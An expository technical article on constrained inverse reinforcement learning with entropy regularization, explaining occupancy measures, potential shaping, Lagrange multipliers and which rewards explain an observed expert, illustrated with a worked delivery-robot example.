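# Identifiability and transferability in entropy-regularized constrained inverse reinforcement learning

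## Constrained decision problems, entropy-regularized experts and the inverse problem

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward, a number that scores each action in each situation, and searches for the behaviour that collects the most of it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the observed behaviour of a competent agent, the expert, and searches for a reward that would explain it. Stuart Russell introduced the idea in 1998. Ng and Russell (2000) developed algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and identified its central difficulty, which is that many rewards usually fit the same behaviour.

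In the constrained version, the expert also respects limits. For example, a driver wants to arrive soon but keeps a distance from other cars, and an observer who overlooks the limit on distance will misread the driver's goal. Identifiability concerns how much of the reward, or of the limits, the expert's behaviour determines. Transferability concerns how much is lost by optimizing the recovered reward instead of the expert's true reward in an environment where the same actions have different effects. Most of the exact results assume an entropy-regularized expert, which receives a small bonus for choosing at random.

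### States, actions, rewards and a cap

A Markov decision process (MDP) models repeated choice. At each step, an agent in state s takes an action a, receives the reward r(s,a), and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). P is called the dynamics, or transition law. The agent starts in a state drawn from a distribution ν₀, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward received t steps later by γᵗ. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Solving the MDP means finding a policy that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards.

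In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), every state-action pair has a cost as well as a reward, and the expected discounted total cost must stay at or below a threshold b. The costs form a matrix Ψ with one column per constraint, which reduces to a single column c when there is only one constraint.

An invented example is a delivery robot that works between a dry aisle and a wet loading bay where it may slip. From the aisle, the action "detour" keeps it in the aisle, and "shortcut" takes it into the bay and earns a reward of 2. From the bay, either action returns it to the aisle and earns nothing. Each step in the bay has a cost of 1, and the operator caps the share of time spent there at a fifth, so b = 0.2. The robot starts in the aisle, and γ is 0.9. Every figure about the robot follows from the definitions by direct calculation. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained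 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) tests its theorems on a larger counterpart, a gridworld with 36 cells, four directions of movement, a 10% chance of slipping to a random neighbouring cell, and two hazard zones with a cap of 0.02 on each.

### Occupancy measures

Because the cap limits time, it helps to describe a policy by how it spends its time. The occupancy measure of a policy is

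μ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries of μ add up to one, so μ(s,a) is the share of discounted time that the policy spends on the pair (s,a). On the same scale, the total reward is rᵀμ and the constraint is Ψᵀμ ≤ b.

Only some vectors are occupancy measures. A non-negative μ belongs to some policy exactly when it satisfies the flow equation

(E − γP)ᵀμ = (1 − γ)ν₀.

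Here the matrix E copies a function's value at each state to every action available there, and the matrix P gives the function's expected value at the next state. In each row of the equation, the time spent in a state equals the share that starts there plus γ times the share that flows in.

Suppose the robot takes the shortcut with probability 5/18, about 0.28, and picks either action with equal probability in the bay.

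| State and action | Reward r | Cost c | Row of E − γP (aisle, bay) | Occupancy μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aisle, detour | 0 | 0 | 0.1, 0 | 0.578 |
| aisle, shortcut | 2 | 0 | 1, −0.9 | 0.222 |
| bay, detour | 0 | 1 | −0.9, 1 | 0.1 |
| bay, shortcut | 0 | 1 | −0.9, 1 | 0.1 |

Multiplying the aisle entries by μ gives 0.058 + 0.222 − 0.18 = 0.1, which is 1 − γ, as required for the starting state. The bay entries give −0.2 + 0.2 = 0. The robot spends a fifth of its time in the bay, which is exactly the cap.

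This change of variables is useful because reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure but not in the policy. If p is the probability of taking the shortcut, the bay's share of time is 0.9p/(1 + 0.9p), which is nonlinear in p. A robot that never takes the shortcut spends no time in the bay, one that always takes it spends 47% of its time there, and one that takes it with probability 1/2 spends 31%, above the midpoint of 24%. Averaging the occupancy measures of the first two robots does give 24%. This average also satisfies the flow equation, and it corresponds to a policy that takes the shortcut with probability of about 0.34.

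The valid occupancy measures form a polytope, each constraint adds a linear inequality, and the CMDP becomes a linear program. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits this result to Eitan Altman's 1999 work on constrained MDPs. Dividing μ(s,a) by the total occupancy of state s gives the policy π(a|s). *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that this fails only in states with zero occupancy, where any choice of action will do. An observer therefore learns nothing about the expert's choices in states the expert never visits.

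The theorems also need Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy to satisfy every constraint strictly. The robot's cap of 0.2 meets the condition, since a robot that rarely takes the shortcut stays far below it. A cap of zero does not, because no policy can spend less than zero time in the bay. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call such a limit a hard constraint. They call a limit above the attainable minimum a soft constraint, which tolerates some costly episodes as long as the average stays under the threshold. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses occupancy measures to prove that Slater's condition guarantees strong duality, so a suitable penalty on the cost can replace the cap. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also use the condition in their proofs to obtain a policy that gives every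 state-action pair a positive share of time.

### Entropy regularization and the soft-optimal policy

Without further assumptions, an unconstrained MDP always has an optimal policy that picks one fixed action in each state. Observed experts are rarely that consistent. Entropy regularization models their variation by adding a bonus to the objective:

maximize (1 − γ) E Σₜ γᵗ [ r(sₜ,aₜ) + τ H(π(·|sₜ)) ], with H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s).

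The entropy H is zero when the choice is deterministic and largest when it is uniformly random. The temperature τ > 0 converts entropy into units of reward; papers also write it as β, λ or 1/η.

The solution has a closed form. Let Q(s,a) be the value of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards, and V(s) the value of being in s. Then

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′),

V(s) = τ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/τ),

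π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ).

The last line is the soft-optimal policy, which picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ). Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives it for a single state, where the agent chooses probabilities qₐ to maximize Σ qₐQₐ + τH(q). Setting the derivative to zero gives Qₐ − τ log qₐ − τ − η = 0, where η is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, so qₐ ∝ exp(Qₐ/τ). Substituting this into the objective gives the logarithm in the formula for V. Kang also shows that each round of updating Q by these equations multiplies any error by at most γ, so the equations have exactly one solution.

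The smallest example has one state and two actions with rewards 0 and 2. Both actions lead to the same future, which cancels out, so at τ = 1 their probabilities are 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.12 and e²/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.88, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report for the same case. Always taking the better action would earn 2 per step, while the soft-optimal policy earns 1.76 in reward and 0.37 in entropy, for a total of 2.13. The better action's probability rises to 0.98 at τ = 0.5 and falls to 0.62 at τ = 4.

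With several states, future values no longer cancel. In the aisle the robot faces the same immediate rewards, 0 and 2, but the shortcut is followed by a step in the bay that earns nothing. Without the cap, solving the equations at τ = 1 gives the shortcut a probability of 0.78, which puts the robot in the bay 41% of the time. This exceeds the cap of 0.2, so the cap binds and lowers the probability to 0.28, the policy in the table above.

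Entropy regularization makes the optimum unique. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a strictly convex penalty on the policy, such as negative entropy, is also strictly convex as a function of the occupancy measure, so the regularized CMDP maximizes a strictly concave function over a convex set. Entropy regularization also gives every action a positive probability, because the gradient of the entropy grows without bound as a probability approaches zero. The model therefore cannot represent an expert who never takes an available action, under any finite reward. Regularizers whose gradients grow in this way are called steep, and some of the results extend from entropy to all of them.

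In the dynamic discrete choice models used in econometrics, the agent always takes the best action, but its payoffs include random shocks that the observer cannot see. Kang proves that when these shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with the matching scale, such a model implies the same Q, policy and distribution of trajectories as the entropy-regularized model. Data on states and actions, however much is collected, therefore cannot distinguish an expert who randomizes from one with hidden shocks.

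The policy depends on r and τ only through the ratio r/τ, so doubling both leaves the policy unchanged. The observer can therefore learn a reward only relative to the temperature, and the theorems take τ as given.

### Three inverse problems

In the idealized inverse problem, an observer knows the states, actions, dynamics, discount, temperature and the expert's exact occupancy measure. The task is to find the explaining set, which is the set of all rewards that make the expert's behaviour optimal. In practice, the observer has only finitely many recorded trajectories, which adds statistical error.

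The problem is ill-posed in two ways. First, many rewards lead to the same policy. In the one-state example, the rewards (0, 2), (5, 7) and (−2, 0) all produce the probabilities 0.12 and 0.88. With several states, potential shaping gives a larger family of reward changes that leave the policy unchanged. Second, without regularization, one reward can make many policies optimal. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any expert and gives no information about the task. Ng and Russell proposed to avoid such answers by picking the reward that best separates the observed policy from its alternatives. Entropy regularization removes the second problem but not the first, because under a constant reward only the uniformly random policy is optimal, while many rewards still lead to the same policy.

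Constraints split the inverse problem into three, according to what the observer already knows. In constrained IRL, the setting of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, the observer knows the costs and thresholds and infers the reward. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), the observer knows the reward and infers the constraint. The usual ICRL method, as Liu and colleagues describe it, computes the best policy under the current guess of the constraint, marks as forbidden what this policy visits and the expert avoids, and repeats until the policy matches the expert. For example, *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) infers constraints from expert demonstrations in settings that range from known formulas to simulated robots. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*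 (2026) notes that different sets of constraints may explain the same demonstrations, so the answer need not be unique here either, and that ICRL by convention looks for the smallest set that makes the demonstrations most likely.

Recovering both the reward and the constraint is harder because different combinations of the two can produce the same behavior. The robot takes the shortcut 28% of the time because the shortcut's reward is 2 and a cap restrains the robot. A robot with no cap and a shortcut reward of −1.29 would behave identically, so no number of demonstrations from this one building could distinguish them. Some methods still attempt joint recovery. For example, *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) combines a set of forbidden states with preference weights for several types of expert.

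### Imitating an expert and identifying a reward

This ambiguity does not matter if the goal is only to reproduce the expert's performance in the original setting. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert, even though it may never find the expert's reward. Behavioural cloning fits a policy directly to the recorded actions without inferring a reward.

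Ng and Russell called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*), and transferability is the main reason to want it. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues give the example of drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track for a car that will run on city streets (*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ask whether a reward learned from one car in one city can train a different car in a different city (*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

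If the robot moves to a building where each step in the bay has a 50% chance of getting it stuck there for another step, a copied policy breaks the cap. Taking the shortcut with the same probability of 0.28 raises the robot's share of time in the bay from 20% to 31%. Someone who knows the reward and the cap can solve the new problem and find that this probability must drop to 0.15 or below. The two indistinguishable robots also behave differently if the floor dries and the operator lifts the cap. The robot with a reward of 2 then takes the shortcut with probability 0.78, while the one that mildly dislikes the shortcut stays at 0.28.

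However, recovering a reward does not always work better than copying the expert. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) generated random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, gave each method 100 expert trajectories, and tested the results on 1,000 unseen dynamics. They measured the largest shortfall against the optimal policy for the true reward. When the ten training dynamics differed strongly from one another, the shortfall was 0.15 for behavioural cloning from one of them, 0.18 for a reward learned from one of them, and 0.03 for a reward learned from demonstrations spread across all ten. They attribute the poor result of the single-dynamics reward to the parts of the reward that one set of dynamics leaves undetermined, however many demonstrations the expert gives.

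## Which rewards explain an unconstrained expert

Under one set of dynamics, the rewards that explain a soft-optimal expert with no constraints are exactly those of the form τ log π plus a potential-shaping term. The observer can compute τ log π from the expert's choices, so only the shaping term is undetermined. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved this for finite state and action spaces in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour credit Skalse and colleagues (2022) with the same result, and Kang traces it back to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), who proved it for the dynamic discrete choice models of econometrics.

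### One reward for every value function

Potential shaping starts from any function v that assigns a number to each state. It adds to the reward

u(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′).

The shaping subspace U_P is the set of all reward changes of the form (E − γP)v under dynamics P, where v is a function of the state. Such a change adds v(s) to the reward in state s and subtracts the expected discounted v of the next state. Along a trajectory, these terms cancel in expectation until only the v of the starting state remains, which the agent's actions don't affect.

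The theorem fixes a policy π that gives every action a positive probability. For every function v, exactly one reward has v as its soft value function and π as its soft-optimal policy:

r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′).

One half of the proof shows that every reward that explains the expert has this form. The soft-optimal policy satisfies τ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where Q(s,a) is r(s,a) plus the discounted expectation of V at the next state. Solving for r gives the formula with v = V.

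The other half starts from an arbitrary v, builds r from the formula, and checks that v is the soft value function of that reward. If V were equal to v, then Q(s,a) would be τ log π(a|s) + v(s). The equation for V would then read

V(s) = τ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/τ) = v(s) + τ log Σₐ π(a|s) = v(s),

because the probabilities add up to one. So v solves the equation. To show that nothing else does, Cao and colleagues take any solution V and set g = (V − v)/τ. At the state where g is smallest, Jensen's inequality shows that g is at least γ times an average of g over next states, and hence at least γ times its own minimum. Since γ is below 1, the minimum cannot be negative. The mirror-image argument shows that the maximum cannot be positive, so g is zero everywhere. The soft-optimal policy is then exp((Q − v)/τ), which equals π.

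Counting parameters gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk entries, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers because its probabilities sum to one in each state. The n missing numbers are the values of v. A constant v adds the same constant to every reward, which doesn't affect the optimal policy. The other n − 1 directions can change the optimal policy once the dynamics change.

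The delivery robot without its cap shows how much the rewards that explain one expert can differ. At τ = 1 it takes the shortcut with probability 0.78, and in the bay it picks either action with equal probability. Every reward in this table produces exactly that behaviour.

| v (aisle, bay) | Reward for detour in aisle | Reward for shortcut in aisle | Reward for either action in bay |
|---|---|---|---|
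| 0, 0 | −1.51 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 15.12, 14.30 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 15.12, 16.52 | 0 | 0 | 2.22 |
| 15.12, 19.30 | 0 | −2.5 | 5 |

The top row is τ log π, and the row below it is the true reward. In the next row, the robot earns nothing for the shortcut and 2.22 for each step in the bay. The bay is always one step away and the robot spends one step there, so 2.22 on arrival is worth 0.9 × 2.22 = 2 when the robot chooses. The two rewards lead to different behavior in the building with the sticky floor, where the robot can get stuck in the bay. Without a cap, the robot that earns 2 for the shortcut lowers its probability of taking it to 0.73, while the one that earns 2.22 per step in the bay raises that probability to 0.85.

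### The geometry of shaping

The flow equation gives a second way to see the result. For a shaping change u = (E − γP)v and any occupancy measure μ, it implies that

uᵀμ = vᵀ(E − γP)ᵀμ = (1 − γ)vᵀν₀,

and μ no longer appears on the right. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to every policy's total reward. In other words, U_P is perpendicular to the difference between any two occupancy measures.

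If v = 0 in the aisle and v = 1 in the bay, the shaping change is −0.9 for the shortcut, 0 for the detour and 1 for either action in the bay. This change has no effect on the reward of a robot that never takes the shortcut. A robot that always takes it spends 52.6% of its time on the shortcut and 47.4% in the bay, so it loses 0.9 × 0.526 = 0.474 on the shortcut and gains 0.474 in the bay, for a net change of zero.

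The theorem also follows from the optimality condition of the expert's problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write that problem as maximizing rᵀμ − f(μ), where the regularizer f is here −τ times the average entropy of the action choice. The gradient of f at μ is τ log π. If every entry of the expert's μ is positive, the expert can shift a little time in any direction that the flow equation allows. No such shift can improve on an optimum, so r − τ log π must be perpendicular to all of them. When every state is reachable, the vectors perpendicular to all of these shifts form exactly U_P. The argument uses entropy only to supply the gradient and to guarantee that every entry of μ is positive.

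### Steepness

A regularizer is steep if its gradient grows without bound as an action's probability approaches zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, under any steep regularizer, the optimal policy uses every action and the set of rewards that explain an unconstrained expert is ∇f(μ) + U_P. Entropy and relative entropy are steep, but the squared norm and the sparse Tsallis entropy are not, and using no regularizer does not meet the condition either.

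Their example again uses the single state with two actions and rewards 0 and 2. Under entropy with τ = 1, the logarithm of the odds, 0.88 to 0.12, is 2, so the observer recovers the gap between the rewards exactly. With the penalty ‖μ‖²/2 in place of entropy, an expert who takes the better action with probability p maximizes 2p − (p² + (1 − p)²)/2. The derivative, 3 − 2p, stays positive up to p = 1, so the expert always takes the better action. The same happens for every gap of 1 or more, so the observer learns only that the gap is at least 1.

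The squared norm is strictly convex, so each reward still has a single optimal policy, but this does not guarantee that the reward can be recovered from the policy. Information is lost only at the boundary. With a gap of 0.5, the same expert would choose the better action with probability 0.75, and the observer could calculate the gap as 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. In a larger problem, the reward of any state-action pair that the expert never uses can be lowered by any amount without changing the behaviour. Each unused pair therefore adds a one-sided freedom on top of U_P.

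If the regularizer is steep, only an infinitely bad reward for reversing can explain a driver who never reverses on a motorway. The squared norm is not steep, so a finite reward can explain that driver, but the condition on the reward becomes an inequality. The theorem is therefore exact partly because it assumes steepness, which is a strong assumption about how experts treat their worst options.

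### Four premises and what happens when they fail

The theorem assumes that the expert is soft-optimal and visits every state, and that the observer knows the temperature, dynamics and discount. The robot example shows how large the errors are when one of these assumptions fails. Suppose the shortcut has reward 2, everything else has reward 0, and the observer knows about the zeros. The zeros fix v, so the formula returns a single reward for the shortcut. Each row of the table after the first violates one assumption.

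| What the observer gets wrong | Robot's shortcut probability | Inferred reward for the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.78 | 2.00 |
| The robot applies the exponential rule to values computed without an entropy bonus | 0.74 | 1.65 |
| The temperature is 2, and the observer assumes 1 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| The discount is 0.9, and the observer assumes 0.5 | 0.78 | 1.67 |
| The robot wrongly believes that the bay can hold it for another step | 0.73 | 1.55 |

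One objection to soft-optimality is that people do not maximize entropy. Observing an expert in one environment cannot reveal this mistake, because the theorem shows that every policy that uses all actions is soft-optimal for some reward. The 1.65 in the table comes from a perfect fit to the robot's behaviour, even though the robot follows a different rule from Bayesian IRL, in which action probabilities are proportional to exp(Q*/τ) and Q* is the ordinary optimal value without entropy. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats this rule, soft-optimality and plain optimality as the three common models of an expert.

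One reply is that the premise also covers experts who respond to hidden Gumbel shocks instead of randomizing. Another is that a limited family of candidate rewards, such as weighted sums of a few features, makes the model refutable, because some policies are then not soft-optimal for any reward in the family. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that, in that case and with unlimited data, the standard min-max method picks the reward in the family whose soft-optimal policy is closest to the expert's, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their trajectory distributions. This guarantee covers behaviour and does not ensure that the chosen reward resembles the expert's.

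If the temperature is unknown, the scale of the reward cannot be identified, because the policy depends only on r/τ. This is why the observer in the table reports 1 instead of 2. The error does no harm as long as the reward is used with the assumed temperature, but it matters when someone adds a quantity in absolute units. The observer would expect a toll of 0.5 on each shortcut to remove half of its reward, when it removes a quarter. One known reward gap is enough to recover the scale. In the one-state example, an observer who knows that the two actions' rewards differ by 2 and sees odds of e² to 1 can conclude that τ = 1.

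To recover the reward, the observer needs to know the dynamics that the expert assumed, which may differ from the true dynamics P. The observer can estimate P from the recorded transitions, and Cao and colleagues give simple counting estimates that converge as the trajectory grows. In the last row of the table, however, the robot plans for a sticky floor that does not exist, and the observer mistakes its caution for a weaker preference for the shortcut. Counting transitions cannot expose this error, because the observer's estimate of the true dynamics is correct.

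The discount is even harder to determine, because for every value of γ the theorem gives a set of rewards that explain the behaviour equally well. An observer can still check how much the inferred reward depends on γ. For the robot, the inferred reward is 1.26 + 0.82γ, which lies between 1.26 and 2.08, so the observer would conclude that the shortcut is attractive whatever the discount. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy IRL methods tacitly assume γ = 0, meaning that the agent ignores the future, when they take a trajectory's probability to be proportional to the exponential of its summed rewards.

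Entropy partly guarantees that the expert visits every state. The expert tries every action, so it misses only states that no policy can reach from the start. To learn the policy from one long trajectory, Cao and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. In an environment with one-way doors, the observer needs repeated starts instead. If a robot cannot enter a locked storeroom, all k rewards in that room are free, compared with only one free number at a visited state. This extra freedom is harmless until someone unlocks the room, when the recovered reward is uninformative there.

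### Choosing one reward from the set

An observer who needs a single reward can bring in outside knowledge. The classical device in econometrics is the anchor action. In each state the observer declares the reward of one action to be known, usually zero. Kang gives Magnac and Thesmar's proof that this identifies everything else. At the anchor action a_s, the formula with r = 0 becomes

v(s) = γ Σ P(s′|s,a_s) v(s′) − τ log π(a_s|s),

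a linear equation with exactly one solution. If the detour is the robot's anchor, then v(aisle) = 0.9 v(aisle) + 1.51, so v(aisle) = 15.12. In the bay, v = 0.9 × 15.12 + 0.69 = 14.30. These values give a reward of 2 for the shortcut.

Kang is right that in one environment the anchor is a normalization and not a restriction, because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. Once the dynamics change, the anchor is a factual claim that can be wrong. Suppose another observer assumes that the reward depends only on the state. In the robot's problem this also fixes the reward up to a constant, because only a constant v changes the rewards of the detour and the shortcut by the same amount. The result is 2.22 per step in the bay. Both observers explain the demonstrations perfectly, but on the sticky floor one predicts a shortcut probability of 0.73 and the other 0.85.

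Adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to separate reward from shaping by training a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from a policy's. Kang shows that even perfect training identifies only log π. For the method to recover a reward from log π, the reward must depend only on the state, the dynamics must be deterministic, the transitions must be sufficiently connected and well covered, and training must reach its exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity remains.

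Without outside knowledge, the observer needs a rule for choosing. Many methods return whichever member of the set their algorithm happens to find. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead propose that the observer first name the task, such as planning under new dynamics, and then pick the answer with the smallest worst-case loss over the rewards in the set. The size of that loss shows whether the data suffice for the task.

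Their illustration estimates how strongly a person prefers one policy to another from six pieces of feedback, including a demonstration. Across the rewards consistent with the feedback, the difference in value ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which is off by at most 0.82, whereas an estimate based on an arbitrary reward from the consistent set could be off by as much as 1.64. The true value was 0.39. For planning, the rule needs a bound on the rewards because U_P extends without limit in each of its directions, which would otherwise make the worst-case loss infinite.

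Lazzati and Metelli, in their work on reward centroids, average the explaining rewards instead. They show that the policy with the smallest average loss over a set of rewards is optimal for the average reward. Their set contains the explaining rewards whose soft values V and soft advantages Q − V stay within fixed bounds. They reject the simpler choice of rewards between −1 and 1 because it gives more weight to some expert policies than to others. If the expert visits every state, the average is log π after rescaling. This follows from the base theorem, because v ranges over a box centred on zero within the bounds, so the shaping terms cancel in the average, leaving τ log π.

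Using this average amounts to imitating the expert. With v = 0, the shaping term in the formula vanishes for any P, so an entropy-regularized agent with reward τ log π repeats the expert's policy under all dynamics. On the sticky floor, it would still take the shortcut with probability 0.78. Lazzati and Metelli plan without the entropy bonus, so their policy is not an exact copy, but the result is similar. In a 10 × 10 grid where a new environment reverses the effect of the arrow actions, their policy closely resembles one that mimics the expert's occupancy measure. Getting more than imitation from a single environment requires additional information.

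Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, select one reward by a least-squares criterion, weighted by how often the expert visits each state-action pair. This gives statistical estimates a well-defined target. They describe this as choosing a representative, and the ambiguity remains.

### Infinite state and action spaces

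Steering angles and positions are continuous, so a theory limited to finite state and action spaces leaves out much of robotics. Belomestny and colleagues prove the same formula for general state spaces with finitely many actions, provided the functions v are square-integrable under the expert's long-run state distribution. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) allow both states and actions to be infinite. They work with Borel spaces, which include the usual continuous ones, and with tasks that end after T steps. Rewards are bounded and may change from step to step. The shaping term at step t is ψₜ(s) minus the expected value of ψₜ₊₁ at the next state, and ψ is zero after the last step.

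In this setting, two rewards give the same action densities at every state and action exactly when they differ by shaping. But an observer sees only trajectories, and two rewards give the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by shaping plus a function that is zero, with probability one, on everything the expert does. The reward can therefore also take any value on events that have probability zero under the expert. For example, if a car chooses its steering angle from a continuous density, a bonus of a million for steering at exactly 10 degrees changes nothing, because that exact angle has probability zero. With entropy regularization, all soft-optimal policies give probability zero to the same events, so the ambiguity has the same form whichever reward is the true one.

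When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the result gives a test that a computer can run. Demonstrations cannot reveal a change in the weights if and only if the second derivative of the optimal regularized value is zero in the direction of that change. These directions are the same for every set of weights, so the observer can find them without knowing the expert's weights.

A finite horizon can also reduce the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that if the reward is the same at every step and the payoff at the end is known, the expert's changing policy can determine the reward up to a constant. At the last step the continuation value is known, so the policy determines the reward up to one number per state. At earlier steps the policy also depends on later rewards, and each sequence of actions gives a linear equation for those numbers. The method needs a time at which every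 state is possible, and enough variety among the action sequences to make the equations independent.

The reward's values on events of probability zero don't affect a soft-optimal policy, but they can matter once a planner drops the entropy bonus. For example, if the recovered reward is a million for steering at exactly 10 degrees, a soft-optimal car drives as it would without that reward, but an unregularized planner would steer at exactly that angle.

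## What a known binding constraint does to reward recovery

An expert who stops at a cap does not reveal how much further it would have gone. So even an observer who knows the costs Ψ and the threshold b faces more uncertainty about the reward than potential shaping alone would cause. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove that each constraint the expert meets with equality adds exactly one direction in which the reward can grow without changing the expert's behaviour.

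### Replacing the cap with a price

Suppose the operator of the delivery robot removes the cap and instead deducts a penalty ξ from the reward for each step in the bay. At ξ = 0, the robot spends 41% of its time there. The share falls to 32% at ξ = 2 and 17% at ξ = 4. At ξ = 3.65 it is exactly 20%, and the robot follows the same policy as it did under the cap.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's Proposition 3.4 makes this general. If the regularizer f is strictly convex and Slater's condition holds, there is a price ξ ≥ 0 for each constraint such that the constrained expert with reward r behaves exactly like an unconstrained agent with reward r − Ψξ. The prices are the multipliers, and r − Ψξ is the effective reward. The proof uses the Lagrangian

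L(μ, ξ) = rᵀμ − f(μ) + ξᵀ(b − Ψᵀμ),

which charges for costs and refunds the price of the allowance b. For any ξ ≥ 0, the maximum of L over all occupancy measures is at least the constrained optimum, because the last term is non-negative for a policy that respects every cap. Strong duality means that the two values are equal for some ξ. At that ξ the expert's occupancy measure maximizes L, and because L is strictly concave in μ, nothing else does. The refund ξᵀb doesn't depend on μ, so maximizing L amounts to solving an unconstrained problem with reward r − Ψξ.

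*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that strong duality also holds without regularization when rewards are bounded. Without regularization, however, the effective reward no longer uniquely determines the expert's policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's counterexample has one state, two actions with rewards 0 and 1, no regularization, and a cap of 3/4 on the probability of the second action. The Lagrange multiplier is 1, so both actions have an effective reward of 0 and every policy is optimal, including those that exceed the cap.

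With entropy regularization, the multiplier ξ is also easy to compute. *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (Ying, Ding and Lavaei, 2021) shows that the maximum of L is a smooth function of ξ, with slope equal to the threshold minus the policy's constraint value at that ξ. An algorithm can therefore raise ξ when the policy exceeds the threshold and lower it when the policy falls below. With a single constraint, bisection on ξ converges at a linear rate.

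The same substitution appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a policy on people's judgements of its outputs. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) requires the policy to reach a minimum score on a second reward r₂ and penalizes it for moving away from a reference policy π₀. Under Slater's condition, the problem reduces to maximizing r₁ + λr₂ minus the penalty. If the observer knows π₀, the identifiability results below also cover this case, with τ log(π/π₀) in place of τ log π.

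The Lagrange multiplier depends on the whole decision problem, not just on the constraint. In the building where the robot can get stuck in the bay, the multiplier is 2.80 instead of 3.65, even though the reward and the cap of 0.2 are the same.

### The rewards that explain a capped expert

The main theorem uses two ideas from convex analysis. A subgradient of a convex function at a point is the slope of a plane that touches the function there and never rises above it. Where the function is smooth, the gradient is the only subgradient. At a kink there are several, and where the slope becomes infinite, as it does for negative entropy at probability zero, there are none.

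The normal cone of a set at a point μ consists of every direction h in which no point of the set lies further out than μ. For the set of feasible occupancy measures, a reward change h belongs to the normal cone at μ when it gives no other feasible measure a larger gain in return than it gives μ.

Theorem 4.5 states that, under Slater's condition, a feasible μ is optimal for r exactly when r is a subgradient of f at μ plus an element of the normal cone. It also describes that cone, whose elements are sums of three kinds of change:

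- any potential shaping, that is, any element of U_P;
- any non-negative combination of the cost columns of active constraints;
- any reduction in the reward of a state-action pair that the expert never uses.

Corollary 4.7 applies the theorem to the inverse problem. If at least one reward explains the expert, these sums are exactly the explaining set. Corollary 4.10 adds steepness, which guarantees that the expert uses every action, so the last kind of change drops out. For an entropy-regularized expert the explaining set is then

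τ log π + U_P + {Ψα : α ≥ 0, with αᵢ = 0 for every slack constraint i}.

The proof extends the optimality argument for the unconstrained expert. When a cap binds, some moves are possible in one direction but not the reverse, so r − ∇f(μ) need not be perpendicular to them. If f is smooth, optimality requires only that (r − ∇f(μ))ᵀ(μ′ − μ) ≤ 0 for every feasible μ′, which means r − ∇f(μ) lies in the normal cone at μ. This condition is also sufficient because the objective is concave.

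The flow equation contributes U_P to the cone, as it does without a cap. An active cap contributes only positive multiples of its cost column, because it is an inequality. A slack cap contributes nothing, because the expert's cost could rise or fall slightly without exceeding the cap.

If f is not smooth, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the Moreau-Rockafellar theorem from convex analysis to add the subgradients of f to the normal cone. Slater's condition justifies this step.

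The effective reward, r − Ψξ, leads to the same formula. An observer who ignored the constraints would find that it equals τ log π plus shaping, so r equals τ log π plus shaping plus Ψξ. The observer cannot see ξ, and any other non-negative multipliers on the active constraints would be equally consistent with the behaviour.

Without a regularizer, f is zero and only the normal cone remains. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes the rewards of an unregularized, unconstrained expert as this cone, restricted to non-negative rewards that sum to one, which fixes the scale.

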